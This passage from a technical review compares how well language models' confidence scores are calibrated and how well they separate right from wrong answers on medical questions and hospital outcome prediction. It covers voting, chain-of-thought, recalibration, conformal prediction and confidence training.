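| Choice, with "None of the above" added | 4 | 0.616 | 0.678 |
| Choice, then a separate judgement of the winner | 4 | 0.634 | 0.707 |
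| The same, with "None of the above" added | 4 | 0.659 | 0.736 |

Sampling four answers instead of one did not reliably improve ranking. Adding a "None of the above" option was more dependable: it raised the AUROC in 11 of 12 comparisons across the two models and three test sets, while accuracy changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. The model could not select this option as its final answer, and the option's probability served only as a sign that none of the sampled answers seemed right.

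With most of these methods, Ministral-3-3B ranked its medical answers at least as well as GPT-4.1 ranked its own, despite being less than half as accurate. But the best score in the table is the probability that the answer is good minus the probability of "None of the above", which can fall below zero, so it can't be read as a chance of being right without adjustment. To be calibrated, Ministral-3-3B's confidence would have to average about 0.2, and Kapikiran and colleagues do not test whether it does.

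### Better calibration without better ranking

Calibration can also improve while ranking stays the same or gets worse. Martinez (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA*, tested two additions to Qwen2.5-7B: a check of the model's own explanation, and a weighted vote among four "agents", each the same model prompted to answer as a lung, heart, brain or digestive specialist.

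The check works as follows:

1. The model gives an answer, an explanation and a confidence C.
2. It turns the main factual claims in the explanation into four short questions.
3. It answers each question twice, once without seeing the explanation and once with it.
4. A program compares the two answers by the words they share. If a fraction I of the pairs disagree, the confidence becomes C × (1 − I).

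For example, a confidence of 0.90 falls to 0.675 if one of the four pairs disagrees. The table gives the results for the two larger question sets, which have 250 questions each.

| Questions | Set-up | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | One agent | 54.4% | 0.899 | 0.355 | 0.574 |
| MedQA | One agent, checked | 54.4% | 0.424 | 0.178 | 0.556 |
| MedQA | Four agents | 57.2% | 0.905 | 0.336 | 0.587 |
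| MedQA | Four agents, checked | 59.2% | 0.569 | 0.091 | 0.630 |
| MedMCQA | One agent | 42.8% | 0.897 | 0.469 | 0.536 |
| MedMCQA | One agent, checked | 42.8% | 0.460 | 0.271 | 0.503 |
| MedMCQA | Four agents | 46.8% | 0.900 | 0.433 | 0.562 |
| MedMCQA | Four agents, checked | 44.0% | 0.548 | 0.176 | 0.594 |

Checking a single agent lowered the ECE by 42 to 50% on these sets, but it also lowered the AUROC on both. The AUROC also fell on a 100-question MedMCQA set, but rose by 0.141 on a 100-question MedQA set. Martinez explains that the check lowers confidence when the model contradicts itself, which is an imperfect sign of error because a consistent explanation can be wrong and a right answer can come with an inconsistent one.

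Much of the improvement in ECE came from lowering confidence overall. On MedQA, the single agent went from 35.5 percentage points of overconfidence to 12 points of underconfidence. Multiplying every original confidence by 0.6 would have brought the mean to 0.54, almost exactly the accuracy, and left the AUROC unchanged. But choosing that factor requires labelled cases, which Martinez's method is designed to avoid needing. On MedMCQA, mean confidence after checking was only 3 points above the accuracy, but the ECE was still 0.271. The scores had spread out, but they separated correct from incorrect answers barely better than chance (AUROC 0.503).

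Wu, Yu and Zhou introduced the check in *Uncertainty Estimation of Large Language Models in Medical Question Answering* (2024). They tested it on two Llama 2 models and reported only AUROC. Across three medical test sets, its AUROC averaged 0.566 in the 7-billion-parameter model, slightly below the 0.576 of an entropy measure, and 0.605 in the 13-billion-parameter model, where it was the best method. They used a language model to compare the meaning of the paired answers. Martinez instead counted shared words, which may have treated some differences in wording as contradictions. That would lower confidence without detecting errors.

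Combining four unchecked agents raised the AUROC on all four question sets, by 0.013 to 0.041, but reduced the ECE by only 5 to 16%. This supports Martinez's conclusion that checking mainly improves calibration while combining agents improves ranking, but the evidence that combining agents improves ranking is weak. With 250 questions, an AUROC near 0.57 has a standard error of about 0.036. The single-agent baseline was also the lung specialist, which was less accurate than the other agents on average. On the larger MedQA set, the four agents averaged 57.2% accuracy individually, the same as their combined accuracy.

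The choice of questions also limits the result. Martinez mostly chose questions on which at least two agents had disagreed in a quick first pass. This leaves out most of the questions on which the model gives the same wrong answer every time, and consistency checks are least likely to help with those. The full system also took 833 minutes to answer the 250 MedQA questions on one graphics card, compared with 116 minutes for one agent. Martinez did not compare it with self-consistency, so ordinary voting with the same amount of computation might have done as well.

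The way a score is calculated can be enough to lower its ECE. On 50 science questions from GPQA, Ding compared GPT-4.1 mini's agreement rate with a score that averaged the ranks of several confidence measures. The averaged ranks had an ECE of 0.13 and the agreement rate had an ECE of 0.30, but the two scores correlated about equally with correctness, at 0.30 and 0.31. Ranks are spread evenly from lowest to highest, so their average centres on the middle of the scale, which is close to the model's accuracy in the main experiments, where its votes were right about half of the time.

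### Changing only the prompt or the vote

Comparisons between models cannot show how a new prompt would affect any one of them, because the models differ in knowledge and training. A better test uses the same model and questions throughout, and measures both calibration and ranking under direct answering, chain-of-thought and voting. Such tests appear to be rare, but Byun and colleagues ran one on medical images and Welch and colleagues ran one on general images. Madrid-García and colleagues measured both properties in GPT-6 Sol with and without reasoning, but did not test voting. No comparable test seems to exist for a small medical model such as MedGemma 4B on written questions.

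The table counts what happened when chain-of-thought replaced direct answering. Byun and colleagues made 16 comparisons, testing eight models on both yes/no and open questions. Welch and colleagues tested four models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on four subjects: pet breeds, general knowledge, expert exam questions and mathematics with diagrams. Both studies measured calibration with the ECE. To measure ranking, Byun and colleagues used AUROC, while Welch and colleagues mainly used the prediction rejection ratio, which shows how much the error rate falls as a user discards the least confident answers. The ratio is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one.

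| Score | Study | Both better | Both worse | Ranking better, calibration worse | Ranking worse, calibration better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Byun and colleagues | 4 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Agreement rate | Byun and colleagues | 7 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Agreement rate | Welch and colleagues | 12 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Token probability | Welch and colleagues | 0 | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked about its answer | Welch and colleagues | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

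Better ranking with worse calibration was common only for stated confidence, where it occurred in half of the comparisons. For the agreement rate, it occurred in one of 32 comparisons, and ranking and calibration usually improved or worsened together. These results include very small changes, and one ECE that was unchanged to three decimal places counts as better. The comparisons also share models and questions, so they aren't independent.

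Agreement probably ranks answers better and is better calibrated when reasoning makes right answers more frequent and more consistent. On the mathematics test, reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B's votes from 64.1% to 73.6%. The ECE of its agreement rate fell from 0.242 to 0.135, and the rejection ratio rose from 0.345 to 0.684. In Ding's comparison of prompts, chain-of-thought also lowered the ECE of GPT-4.1 mini's votes on GPQA, and the correlation between agreement and correctness rose from 0.26 to 0.38, although the interval for that gain includes zero.

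A small model that lacks the necessary knowledge gains much less from reasoning. On the expert exam questions, Gemma3-4B's votes were right 18.6% of the time without reasoning and 20.3% with it. The ECE of its agreement rate fell from 0.752 to 0.542, which is still extremely high, and its rejection ratio rose only from 0.016 to 0.088. These votes would not be safe to rely on, even with the improved calibration.

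Pet breeds were the exception to the pattern for agreement. In all four models, reasoning improved the ECE but lowered the rejection ratio. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the ECE fell from 0.143 to 0.103 and the rejection ratio fell from 0.525 to 0.264. Naming a breed depends mostly on recognising what is in the picture. Some medical image questions are similar, so reasoning could have the same effect on them, though Welch and colleagues did not test any.

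In Byun and colleagues' figures, replacing stated confidence with voting when the model answers directly improved both ECE and AUROC in 11 of the 16 comparisons. Both got worse in four, which involved the two larger Qwen models on each type of question. Ranking improved while calibration got worse in only one comparison.

Voting compares less favourably with the token probability of a direct answer. In Welch and colleagues' study, voting over ten reasoned samples gave a lower ECE than that probability in 8 of 16 comparisons, but ranked answers worse in 13 by the rejection ratio and in 9 by the correlation between confidence and correctness. Reasoning often made answers more accurate on the mathematics and expert questions, which may justify the extra computation there. However, the votes were often no better than the direct answer's token probability at identifying likely errors.

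## Predicting patient outcomes instead of answering questions

An exam question has a right answer when the model sees it, but nobody knows yet whether a patient will die in hospital, return within 30 days or stay longer than a week. Even a predictor that gave every patient's true risk couldn't identify which of ten patients with a 10% risk will die.

The probability also matters more than the yes-or-no answer, because it guides treatment. Suppose a treatment's benefit to a patient who would otherwise die is four times its harm to a patient who would have survived. If r is the risk of death without treatment, treating does more good than harm on average when 4r > 1 − r, or r > 20%. A patient with a 30% risk should get the treatment, even though survival is the more likely outcome.

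Many of these outcomes are rare, so accuracy is a poor measure of performance. If 2.6% of patients die, a program that predicts survival for everyone is right 97.4% of the time but predicts none of the deaths.

### Why a vote share is not a risk

Suppose a patient has a true 10% risk of death, and a model that reasons well writes ten chains of thought, each ending in "yes" or "no" to whether the patient will die. Survival is much more likely, so every chain should end in "no". The share of votes for death is then 0%, not 10%, and the agreement rate is 100%, although "no" is right for only 90% of such patients.

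More samples would not help. Suppose each chain estimates the risk with a random error (normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points) and answers "yes" when its estimate is above 50%. With many samples, the vote shares would be:

| True risk of death | Share of votes for death |
|---|---|
| 10% | below 0.1% |
| 30% | 2% |
| 45% | 31% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 84% |
| 80% | 99.9% |

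The vote share measures how often the model's estimate crosses 50%, not how large the estimate is. For a patient with a 10% risk of death, the vote share would match the risk only if the model imagined one possible future in each chain and reported death in 10% of the chains. A prompt for the most likely outcome doesn't instruct the model to do this.

On a ward of 1,000 patients, suppose 900 have a 5% risk and 100 have a 30% risk, so that 75 deaths are expected. If the model votes "no" every time for everyone, the scores compare as follows:

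| Score | Outcome AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 0.66 | 0 | 0.064 |
| Vote share | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.075 |

Voting identifies none of the 100 patients who should get the treatment, yet its Brier score is only slightly worse. Even the true risks have an AUROC of only 0.66, because 45 of the 75 deaths occur in the low-risk group. This kind of uncertainty may also help explain why disagreement among samples barely detected errors when Eryılmaz and colleagues' models predicted where emergency patients would go.

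### Votes and reasoning on real patients

Real models can fail in the opposite direction, by predicting death too often. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) asked two open models whether 3,228 intensive-care patients would die in hospital. They sampled ten reasoned answers per patient and used the share of answers predicting death as the estimated risk. They then repeated the test with an added instruction to weigh the evidence for both survival and death.

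| Model and prompt | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, standard | 0.760 | 0.236 | 0.211 |
| gpt-oss-120b, two-sided | 0.755 | 0.205 | 0.185 |
| Qwen3-14B, standard | 0.693 | 0.583 | 0.519 |
| Qwen3-14B, two-sided | 0.708 | 0.575 | 0.507 |

About 13% of the patients in this dataset died. Even if none of them had received any votes for death, they would add only about 0.13 to the Brier score. Most of Qwen3-14B's score of 0.519 must therefore come from survivors who received many votes for death.

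Jang and colleagues also compared token probabilities with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, the probability of the more likely outcome varied widely between 0.5 and 1. With reasoning, gpt-oss-120b gave that outcome a probability of at least 0.9998 for every patient. In 71.7% of this model's replies, the reasoning ended with an explicit verdict just before the answer, which almost completely determined the answer token.

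The reasoning was also often one-sided. For the same patient, one reply listed only signs of deterioration and predicted death, while another listed only signs of recovery and predicted survival. When every chain ends in a probability near 0 or 1, averaging the probabilities gives nearly the same result as counting votes.

In *GLoC-EHR*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested how reasoning affects the ranking of patients by risk. They gave two general models hospital records from MIMIC-IV as text and used the token probability of the answer as the predicted risk. The table gives the outcome AUROC.

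| Model and prompt | Death in hospital | Stay over 7 days | Readmission within 30 days | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, direct | 0.814 | 0.606 | 0.518 | 0.646 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, chain-of-thought | 0.549 | 0.536 | 0.505 | 0.530 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, direct | 0.827 | 0.639 | 0.527 | 0.664 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, chain-of-thought | 0.678 | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.567 |

Chain-of-thought lowered every figure, most of all for death, which direct answering had predicted well. A second chain-of-thought prompt required the models to list evidence from the record before answering, and the means were 0.509 for Qwen and 0.549 for Llama, close to chance. Llama's evidence nearly always matched the record, so misquoting can't explain its poor ranking.

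Extreme probabilities may explain part of the loss. If every score is 0 or 1, the AUROC is the average of the share of deaths that the model flags and the share of survivors that it clears. A model that flagged 60% of deaths and cleared 75% of survivors would have an AUROC of 0.675, no matter how finely it could have graded the risks before reasoning.

Shin and Kim saw this pattern in GLoC-EHR, a model they built on Qwen3-1.7B. After the model learned to imitate written rationales, 99.8% of its answer probabilities were below 0.02 or above 0.98, and its mean AUROC was 0.658. After reinforcement learning, only 31% were that extreme, and the mean AUROC was 0.866. Reinforcement learning also rewarded correct answers, so the less extreme probabilities may not be the only reason the AUROC rose.

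Shin and Kim combined five chains only for the trained reasoning model, by averaging their probabilities. The mean AUROC rose negligibly, from 0.8656 to 0.8668. A version trained to answer directly, without writing any reasoning, reached 0.8731. They report no ECE, but on an outside set of records the reasoning model's average predicted chance of a long stay was 57%, while the actual rate was 31%.

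### Training a small model to weigh both outcomes

Jang and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of written reasoning without the extreme probabilities. Their system, TRIAGE, writes an argument for each possible outcome and then gives the answer token without first stating a conclusion. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in two stages. In the first, the model learned to imitate rationales from a larger model. In the second, reinforcement learning improved its reasoning while further training adjusted the answer probability to match real outcomes.

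The table gives the ECE, then the Brier score. The predicted outcome is the onset of sepsis within six hours for P19 and death in hospital for the other four datasets. The first three models gave a probability after reasoning, without special training. Record2Vec and TimeCAP are earlier methods that combine a language model with a separate trained predictor. The last row, calculated from the outcome rates, gives the scores for assigning every patient the average risk.

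| Method | P19 | eICU | MIMIC-III | P12 | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.161, 0.084 | – | – | 0.085, 0.103 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.321, 0.187 | 0.196, 0.165 | 0.244, 0.174 | 0.263, 0.185 | 0.172, 0.161 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.679, 0.527 | 0.490, 0.382 | 0.609, 0.484 | 0.427, 0.309 | 0.355, 0.262 |
| Record2Vec | 0.292, 0.137 | 0.256, 0.195 | 0.311, 0.207 | 0.298, 0.212 | 0.269, 0.187 |
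| TimeCAP | 0.215, 0.113 | 0.225, 0.173 | 0.230, 0.155 | 0.245, 0.190 | 0.180, 0.138 |
| TRIAGE, first stage | 0.149, 0.091 | 0.172, 0.156 | 0.214, 0.153 | 0.190, 0.149 | 0.174, 0.142 |
| TRIAGE, both stages | 0.039, 0.035 | 0.038, 0.102 | 0.032, 0.077 | 0.044, 0.089 | 0.035, 0.080 |
| Average risk for everyone | 0, 0.039 | 0, 0.145 | 0, 0.115 | 0, 0.122 | 0, 0.116 |

Only the fully trained TRIAGE had a better Brier score on every dataset than always predicting the average risk. GPT-5.1 did so on one of two datasets, and no other method did so on any. Qwen3-4B, the only small model without special training, was by far the worst.

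Two-sided reasoning alone did not produce calibrated risks. The mean ECE was still 0.180 after the first stage, and the second stage lowered it to 0.038. Jang and colleagues had oversampled patients with the rarer outcome in the training data, which may have inflated the first stage's risk estimates.

On P12, they also compared ways of training the first stage. The AUROC was 0.864 for a model trained to answer directly, 0.838 for one trained on one-sided rationales, and 0.869 for TRIAGE. The one-sided model did worst even though its score was an average over ten samples. The gap between TRIAGE and direct answering is well within the margin of error.

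### Good exam calibration, poor risk calibration

A model can be well calibrated on exam questions and badly calibrated on patients. In *MedJev*, Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter model that returns a probability for each option without writing any text. They adapted a version of Qwen3.5-9B on clinical notes from the hospital that supplied the MIMIC-IV data, but did not train it on the outcomes.

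On three sets of medical questions, MedJev's ECE was between 0.028 and 0.063. For death in hospital, it predicted an average risk of 31.2%, but 2.6% of the patients died. The table gives the outcome AUROC, then the ECE.

| Model | Death in hospital | Stay over 7 days | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedJev | 0.926, 0.286 | 0.688, 0.191 | 0.671, 0.272 |
| MedJev, recalibrated | 0.926, 0.007 | 0.688, 0.027 | 0.671, 0.024 |
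| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.899, 0.426 | 0.664, 0.348 | 0.650, 0.372 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.711, 0.02 | 0.421, 0.15 | 0.501, 0.19 |
| XGBoost, trained on local records | 0.902, 0.014 | 0.719, 0.059 | 0.684, 0.046 |

MedJev ranked patients by their risk of death very well, but its scores were on the wrong scale. Recalibration with labelled patients corrected the scale without changing the ranking. The tiny Qwen3.5-2B had the opposite problem, with a much lower ECE for death than MedJev but a far worse AUROC.

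Using fifty labelled patients lowered MedJev's ECE for death to about 0.03. If Lee and colleagues drew these patients at random, the sample would include about one death on average. A sample like that is enough to show that the predicted risks are far too high, but not to check the estimates for the sickest patients.

A calibration correction fitted on one task may not suit another. Lee and colleagues fitted one on MedQA questions and applied it to three other question sets. The ECE rose from 0.028 to 0.038 on one set and from 0.071 to 0.112 on another, and barely changed on the third. They did not test whether a correction fitted for one patient outcome, such as death, works for another, such as readmission.

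### Language models and locally trained models

A hospital with past records can train a conventional model instead. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with gradient-boosted trees, a conventional model that combines many small decision trees, on 1,500 patients for each of two tasks. The language models stated their probabilities at a temperature of zero. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the Brier score.

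| Model | Discharge within 24 hours | Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.537, 0.384 | 0.517, 0.060 |
| GPT-4 | 0.629, 0.251 | 0.602, 0.219 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.847, 0.134 | 0.894, 0.042 |

The trees scored best on both measures in both tasks. For intensive care, GPT-3.5 ranked patients almost at random, despite a respectable-looking Brier score of 0.060. The score was probably this low because few patients needed intensive care and GPT-3.5 gave nearly everyone a low risk. If 5% of patients had needed it, a program that gave everyone a risk of zero would have scored 0.050.

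Both language models are old, and the gap has narrowed for some outcomes. MedJev matched XGBoost, another tree-based method, at predicting death in hospital and came close on readmission, but did worse on admission from the emergency department. However, Lee and colleagues trained XGBoost on at most 1,000 labelled patients. Shin and Kim trained a similar model on almost 25,000 admissions from the same hospital and reached an AUROC of 0.953 for death. Their patients had all stayed at least 48 hours, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a hospital with many records can probably do better than Lee and colleagues' XGBoost model did.

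Adding past patients to the prompt is a less resource-intensive way to use local records. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B, which predicted death within 90 days of discharge for patients across 11 types of cancer. The paper used the token probability as the risk and compared prompts containing only the patient's discharge summary with prompts that also included five past patients and their outcomes.

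| Prompt | Mean accuracy | Predicted to die | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary alone | 75.1% | 36% | 0.227 |
| With five similar patients | 82.8% | 18% | 0.144 |
| With five random patients | 82.7% | 18% | 0.145 |

Adding examples of similar patients lowered the AUROC by 0.034, and adding examples of random patients lowered it by 0.043. The accuracy and the Brier score improved because the model predicted death less often, and 16% of the patients died. Predicting survival for everyone would have been 83.6% accurate, slightly better than either prompt with examples. Using the death rate for each cancer as the prediction for every patient with that cancer would have given a Brier score of about 0.13.

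The wording of the prompt also affected the predictions. With a different prompt for the summary alone, the model predicted death for 69% of patients. A hospital that compared only accuracy or Brier scores could easily mistake a general drop in predicted risk for better knowledge of its patients.

### Stated or token-based probabilities

Researchers disagree about whether a stated probability or a token probability makes a better risk score. Gu and colleagues compared them in *Probabilistic medical predictions of large language models* (2024), using six open models and five medical datasets. According to Jang and colleagues' summary, stated probabilities separated the cases less well than token probabilities, and the gap was larger in smaller models and on datasets where one outcome was rare. Both conditions apply to a small model that predicts deaths in hospital, since most patients survive.

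Two years later, Gu, Wyss and colleagues (2026) reported in a conference abstract, *Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models under Medical Predictions*, that calibration improves as models evolve. Token-based confidence matched stated confidence or became better calibrated. They also noted that recent studies contradict earlier ones. The abstract gives no figures or model names, so it is unclear whether the improvement extends to small models. Their findings are compatible with the earlier work, whose summary concerns how well the probabilities separate cases rather than calibration.

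In *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B whether 660 hospital patients had sepsis, an abnormal heart rhythm or heart failure. Neither token probability nor stated confidence was useful, with mean AUROCs of 0.499 and 0.509 respectively. The paper includes the same warning about next-word probability as their later paper.

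The token probabilities all fell between 0.323 and 0.337, so their calibration depended almost entirely on how common each condition was. For sepsis, which 43% of patients had, the ECE was 0.07, but for heart failure, which 11% had, it was 0.21 in one model and 0.25 in the other. The ECE of stated confidence was usually higher, and it was unstable. In one model, adding the patient's sex to the prompt changed it from 0.77 to 0.01 for heart failure.

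Token probabilities may work better when the model answers directly, and stated probabilities when it reasons first. When Jang and colleagues turned reasoning off, seven values accounted for 86.5% of Qwen3-14B's stated probabilities, compared with 14.0% of its token probabilities, so stated probabilities left many patients tied. With reasoning on, token probabilities collapsed towards 0 and 1, so the researchers used stated probabilities to evaluate the untrained models. In a test of gpt-oss-120b, the share of sampled answers that predicted death ranked patients better than one stated probability only with about 30 samples.

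### Which studies varied reasoning or sampling

Only two of these studies changed how much the model reasoned or how many answers it gave. The others compared models, sources of confidence or prompts.

| Study | Varied the reasoning? | Varied the number of samples? |
|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | Yes | Yes, for ranking in gpt-oss-120b |
| Shin and Kim | Yes | One or five, in their trained model only |
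| Lee and colleagues | No | No |
| Brown and colleagues | No, only the examples | No |
| Zhan and colleagues | No, only the wording and examples | No |
| Gao and colleagues | No | No |
| Gu and colleagues (2026) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Jang and colleagues don't mention either change in their summary of Gu and colleagues' 2024 paper. Shin and Kim's comparison is the most direct evidence on a small model, but it covers only ranking. None of these studies reports the ECE of an untrained small model's predicted risks with and without chain-of-thought on the same patients, or how that ECE changes as the number of samples grows.

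## Correcting confidence after reasoning or voting

If a hospital has cases with known answers, it can recalibrate a model's confidence by measuring how often the model is right at each level of confidence and using that figure instead. Recalibration works for token probabilities, stated percentages and agreement rates, because it changes only the number attached to each answer, not the model itself.

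### Fitting the correction

1. Collect labelled cases like the ones the model will meet. Run the model exactly as it will run in use, and record its raw confidence and whether each answer was right.
2. Fit a function that turns raw confidence into observed accuracy.
3. Apply the function to new labelled cases that played no part in the fitting, and measure the calibration there.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, a and b:

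calibrated confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × s + b))

Here s is the raw confidence. A program chooses the values of a and b that make the recorded right and wrong answers most probable. At the best fit, the mean calibrated confidence equals the accuracy on the fitting cases, so the overconfidence gap on those cases is zero.

In the earlier worked example of voting, 50 of the 70 unanimous answers were right, as were 10 of the 30 answers with an agreement rate of 0.6. Fitting the curve to those 100 answers gives a = 4.02 and b = −3.11.

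| Agreement rate | Calibrated confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 |
| 1.0 | 0.71 |

The example had no answers with rates of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, so those three values depend entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

Platt scaling can't change the AUROC when its slope a is positive, because a strictly increasing function preserves the order of the scores, including ties.

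Isotonic regression requires only that calibrated confidence never falls as raw confidence rises, and it merges neighbouring groups that break this rule. Suppose there are 20 answers at each of three agreement rates, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and 9, 7 and 15 of them are right. The accuracies are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.75, so the first two groups are in the wrong order. The method merges them and gives all 40 answers a confidence of 16/40 = 0.40. Merging creates ties, which can change the AUROC slightly. With few labelled cases, the method can also fit random variation in the data.

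### How much recalibration helps

Byun and colleagues tried both methods on their medical image questions, testing only on questions they had not used for fitting. The table gives the ECE of stated confidence, averaged over the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Questions | Raw | Best alternative prompt | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 0.243 | 0.242 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
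| Open | 0.419 | 0.356 | 0.042 | 0.035 |

Correcting confidence improved calibration much more than any change of prompt did, and it also improved agreement rates. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the calibration error measured with equal-sized bins (ACE) fell from 0.214 to 0.108 on yes/no questions and from 0.400 to 0.098 on open ones.

Noise probably explains part of the difference between those remaining errors of about 0.1 and the much lower ECEs in the table. Each test part held about 134 yes/no questions. If these were split into ten bins of about 13 each, even perfectly calibrated predictions would show an average gap of roughly 0.09 between confidence and accuracy.

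A confidence score can also have a very low ECE and still be useless for identifying wrong answers. On 355 yes/no questions from the SLAKE image collection, Qwen3-VL-32B had an average agreement rate of 1.000 over 20 samples and was right 80.3% of the time. The ECE was 0.197 and the AUROC was 0.500. Platt scaling in effect replaced every 1.0 with about 0.80. The ECE fell to zero but the AUROC stayed at 0.500, so a doctor would know that about one answer in five is wrong, but not which ones.

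### Adding a second signal

To improve the ranking, the correction needs information that the raw confidence lacks. Byun and colleagues added a hallucination score, which estimates how likely it is that an answer doesn't come from the image. The model answers ten times with the original image and ten times with a slightly altered copy that keeps the medical findings, and a program calculates an entropy from the contrast between the two sets of answers. With h as this score, the formula becomes

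calibrated confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × s + b × h + d)).

For agreement rates on open questions, the average fitted values for Qwen3-VL-8B were a = 3.34, b = −0.94 and d = −2.37. With these values, a unanimous answer gets a confidence of 0.73 if h = 0 and 0.51 if h = 1. An answer with an agreement rate of 0.8 and h = 0 gets 0.57, so it now ranks above the unanimous answer with h = 1.

The AUROC rose by an average of 5.3 percentage points across all eight models, both question types and both sources of confidence. The table shows the change for the three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

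| Model | Questions | Agreement rate | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Yes/no | 0.551 → 0.639 | 0.600 → 0.608 |
| InternVL3-8B | Yes/no | 0.663 → 0.677 | 0.522 → 0.545 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Yes/no | 0.598 → 0.597 | 0.558 → 0.547 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Open | 0.643 → 0.750 | 0.710 → 0.771 |
| InternVL3-8B | Open | 0.764 → 0.789 | 0.614 → 0.742 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Open | 0.706 → 0.725 | 0.603 → 0.703 |

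The correction helped stated confidence on open questions most, and it helped little on yes/no questions except for Qwen3-VL-8B's agreement rate. On yes/no questions, the gap between the token probabilities of "yes" and "no" worked better and took less compute. Combining this gap with the agreement rate raised Qwen3-VL-8B's AUROC from 0.551 to 0.789, although the equal-bin error was higher, at 0.149 compared with 0.101 for the hallucination score. This fits the earlier comparisons in which the token probability of a direct answer usually ranked answers better than votes did.

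The score that Testoni and Calixto built from reasoning text, which came close to the entropy of ten answers, also relies on labelled cases. For DeepSeek-R1-70B, their regression amounts to

confidence = 0.827 − 0.093 × tokens − 0.020 × questions − 0.084 × waits,

with the three counts on a normalised scale. Long replies, self-posed questions and the word "Wait" all lower the confidence. Simply adding up the three counts, with no labels, still ranked answers better than token-based scores in most comparisons, so the labels mattered mainly for calibration.

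In s1.1-32B, the coefficient for "Wait" was +0.071, so the same word raised the confidence score. Using one model's formula on the other would therefore move the score in the wrong direction. The method also helped s1.1-32B less in the rarer specialties. Both models are large and write long reasoning, and small models that give short explanations may produce far fewer words to count.

### Returning a set of answers

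Instead of giving one answer a better number, conformal prediction returns a set of answers. It aims for the set to contain the right answer in a chosen share of cases. Testoni and Calixto aimed for 90%:

1. They sampled 20 answers to each of 320 labelled questions per specialty and recorded the share of votes for the correct option.
2. They found the share that the correct option reached in about 90% of those questions.
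3. For each new question, they sampled 20 answers and returned every option that reached that share.

| Model | Votes needed out of 20 | Sets with the right answer | Mean options per set | Accuracy of an ordinary vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7 | 85.5% | 1.08 | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 5 | 93.8% | 1.18 | 89.7% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 4 | 90.1% | 1.40 | 79.9% |

OpenBioLLM, a medical model, gained the most. Its vote was right 79.9% of the time, and with an average of 0.4 options added, the set contained the right answer 90.1% of the time. For a doctor, a set with two diagnoses may be more useful than one diagnosis at 60% confidence, since it includes the alternative to rule out.

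The 90% target applies only on average, and only if new questions resemble the labelled ones. Llama missed it by 4.5 points, a gap too large to be chance on roughly 870 questions. OpenBioLLM met it overall but reached only 86.2% in infectious diseases.

Repeated errors are another limit. On 4.6% of the questions, none of Llama's 20 answers was right, so the set would have missed the right answer whatever the minimum number of votes. The limit would be tighter for small models. In Wang, Wang and Yang's test, Qwen3-8B chose the same wrong option all eight times on about 8% of MedQA questions, so even a set containing every option that received a vote would miss the right answer.

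### Training a model to state calibrated confidence

Training can change how a model sets its stated confidence, so unlike Platt scaling it can also improve the ranking of answers by confidence. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, trained MedGemma-4B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice questions about medical images. They made four versions of each question by pairing either the real image or a black one with either the original wrong options or new ones. Each model answered each version ten times, and its share of right answers became the target for its confidence. Training also taught it to lower its confidence when blacking out the image lowered its accuracy.

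The table compares the result for MedGemma-4B with the untrained model and with SteerConf, which prompts a model at several levels of caution and combines the replies. Each cell gives the ECE, then the AUROC. The training questions came from the first collection.

| Test | Untrained | SteerConf | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 0.146, 0.628 | 0.050, 0.693 | 0.184, 0.926 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.445, 0.533 | 0.302, 0.615 | 0.097, 0.640 |
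| MedXpertQA | 0.656, 0.486 | 0.487, 0.501 | 0.184, 0.514 |

SteerConf clearly had the lowest ECE on OmniMedVQA, and training raised the model's ECE. However, the trained model was far better at identifying its errors. Senoglu and colleagues explain that SteerConf's scores bunch near the model's average accuracy, which keeps the ECE low but does little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Bunched scores are also less well calibrated on harder questions, because accuracy drops and the scores don't drop with it. ConfTuner, an earlier training method, gave the Qwen model an ECE of 0.068 on OmniMedVQA, 0.229 on PMC-VQA and 0.360 on MedXpertQA.

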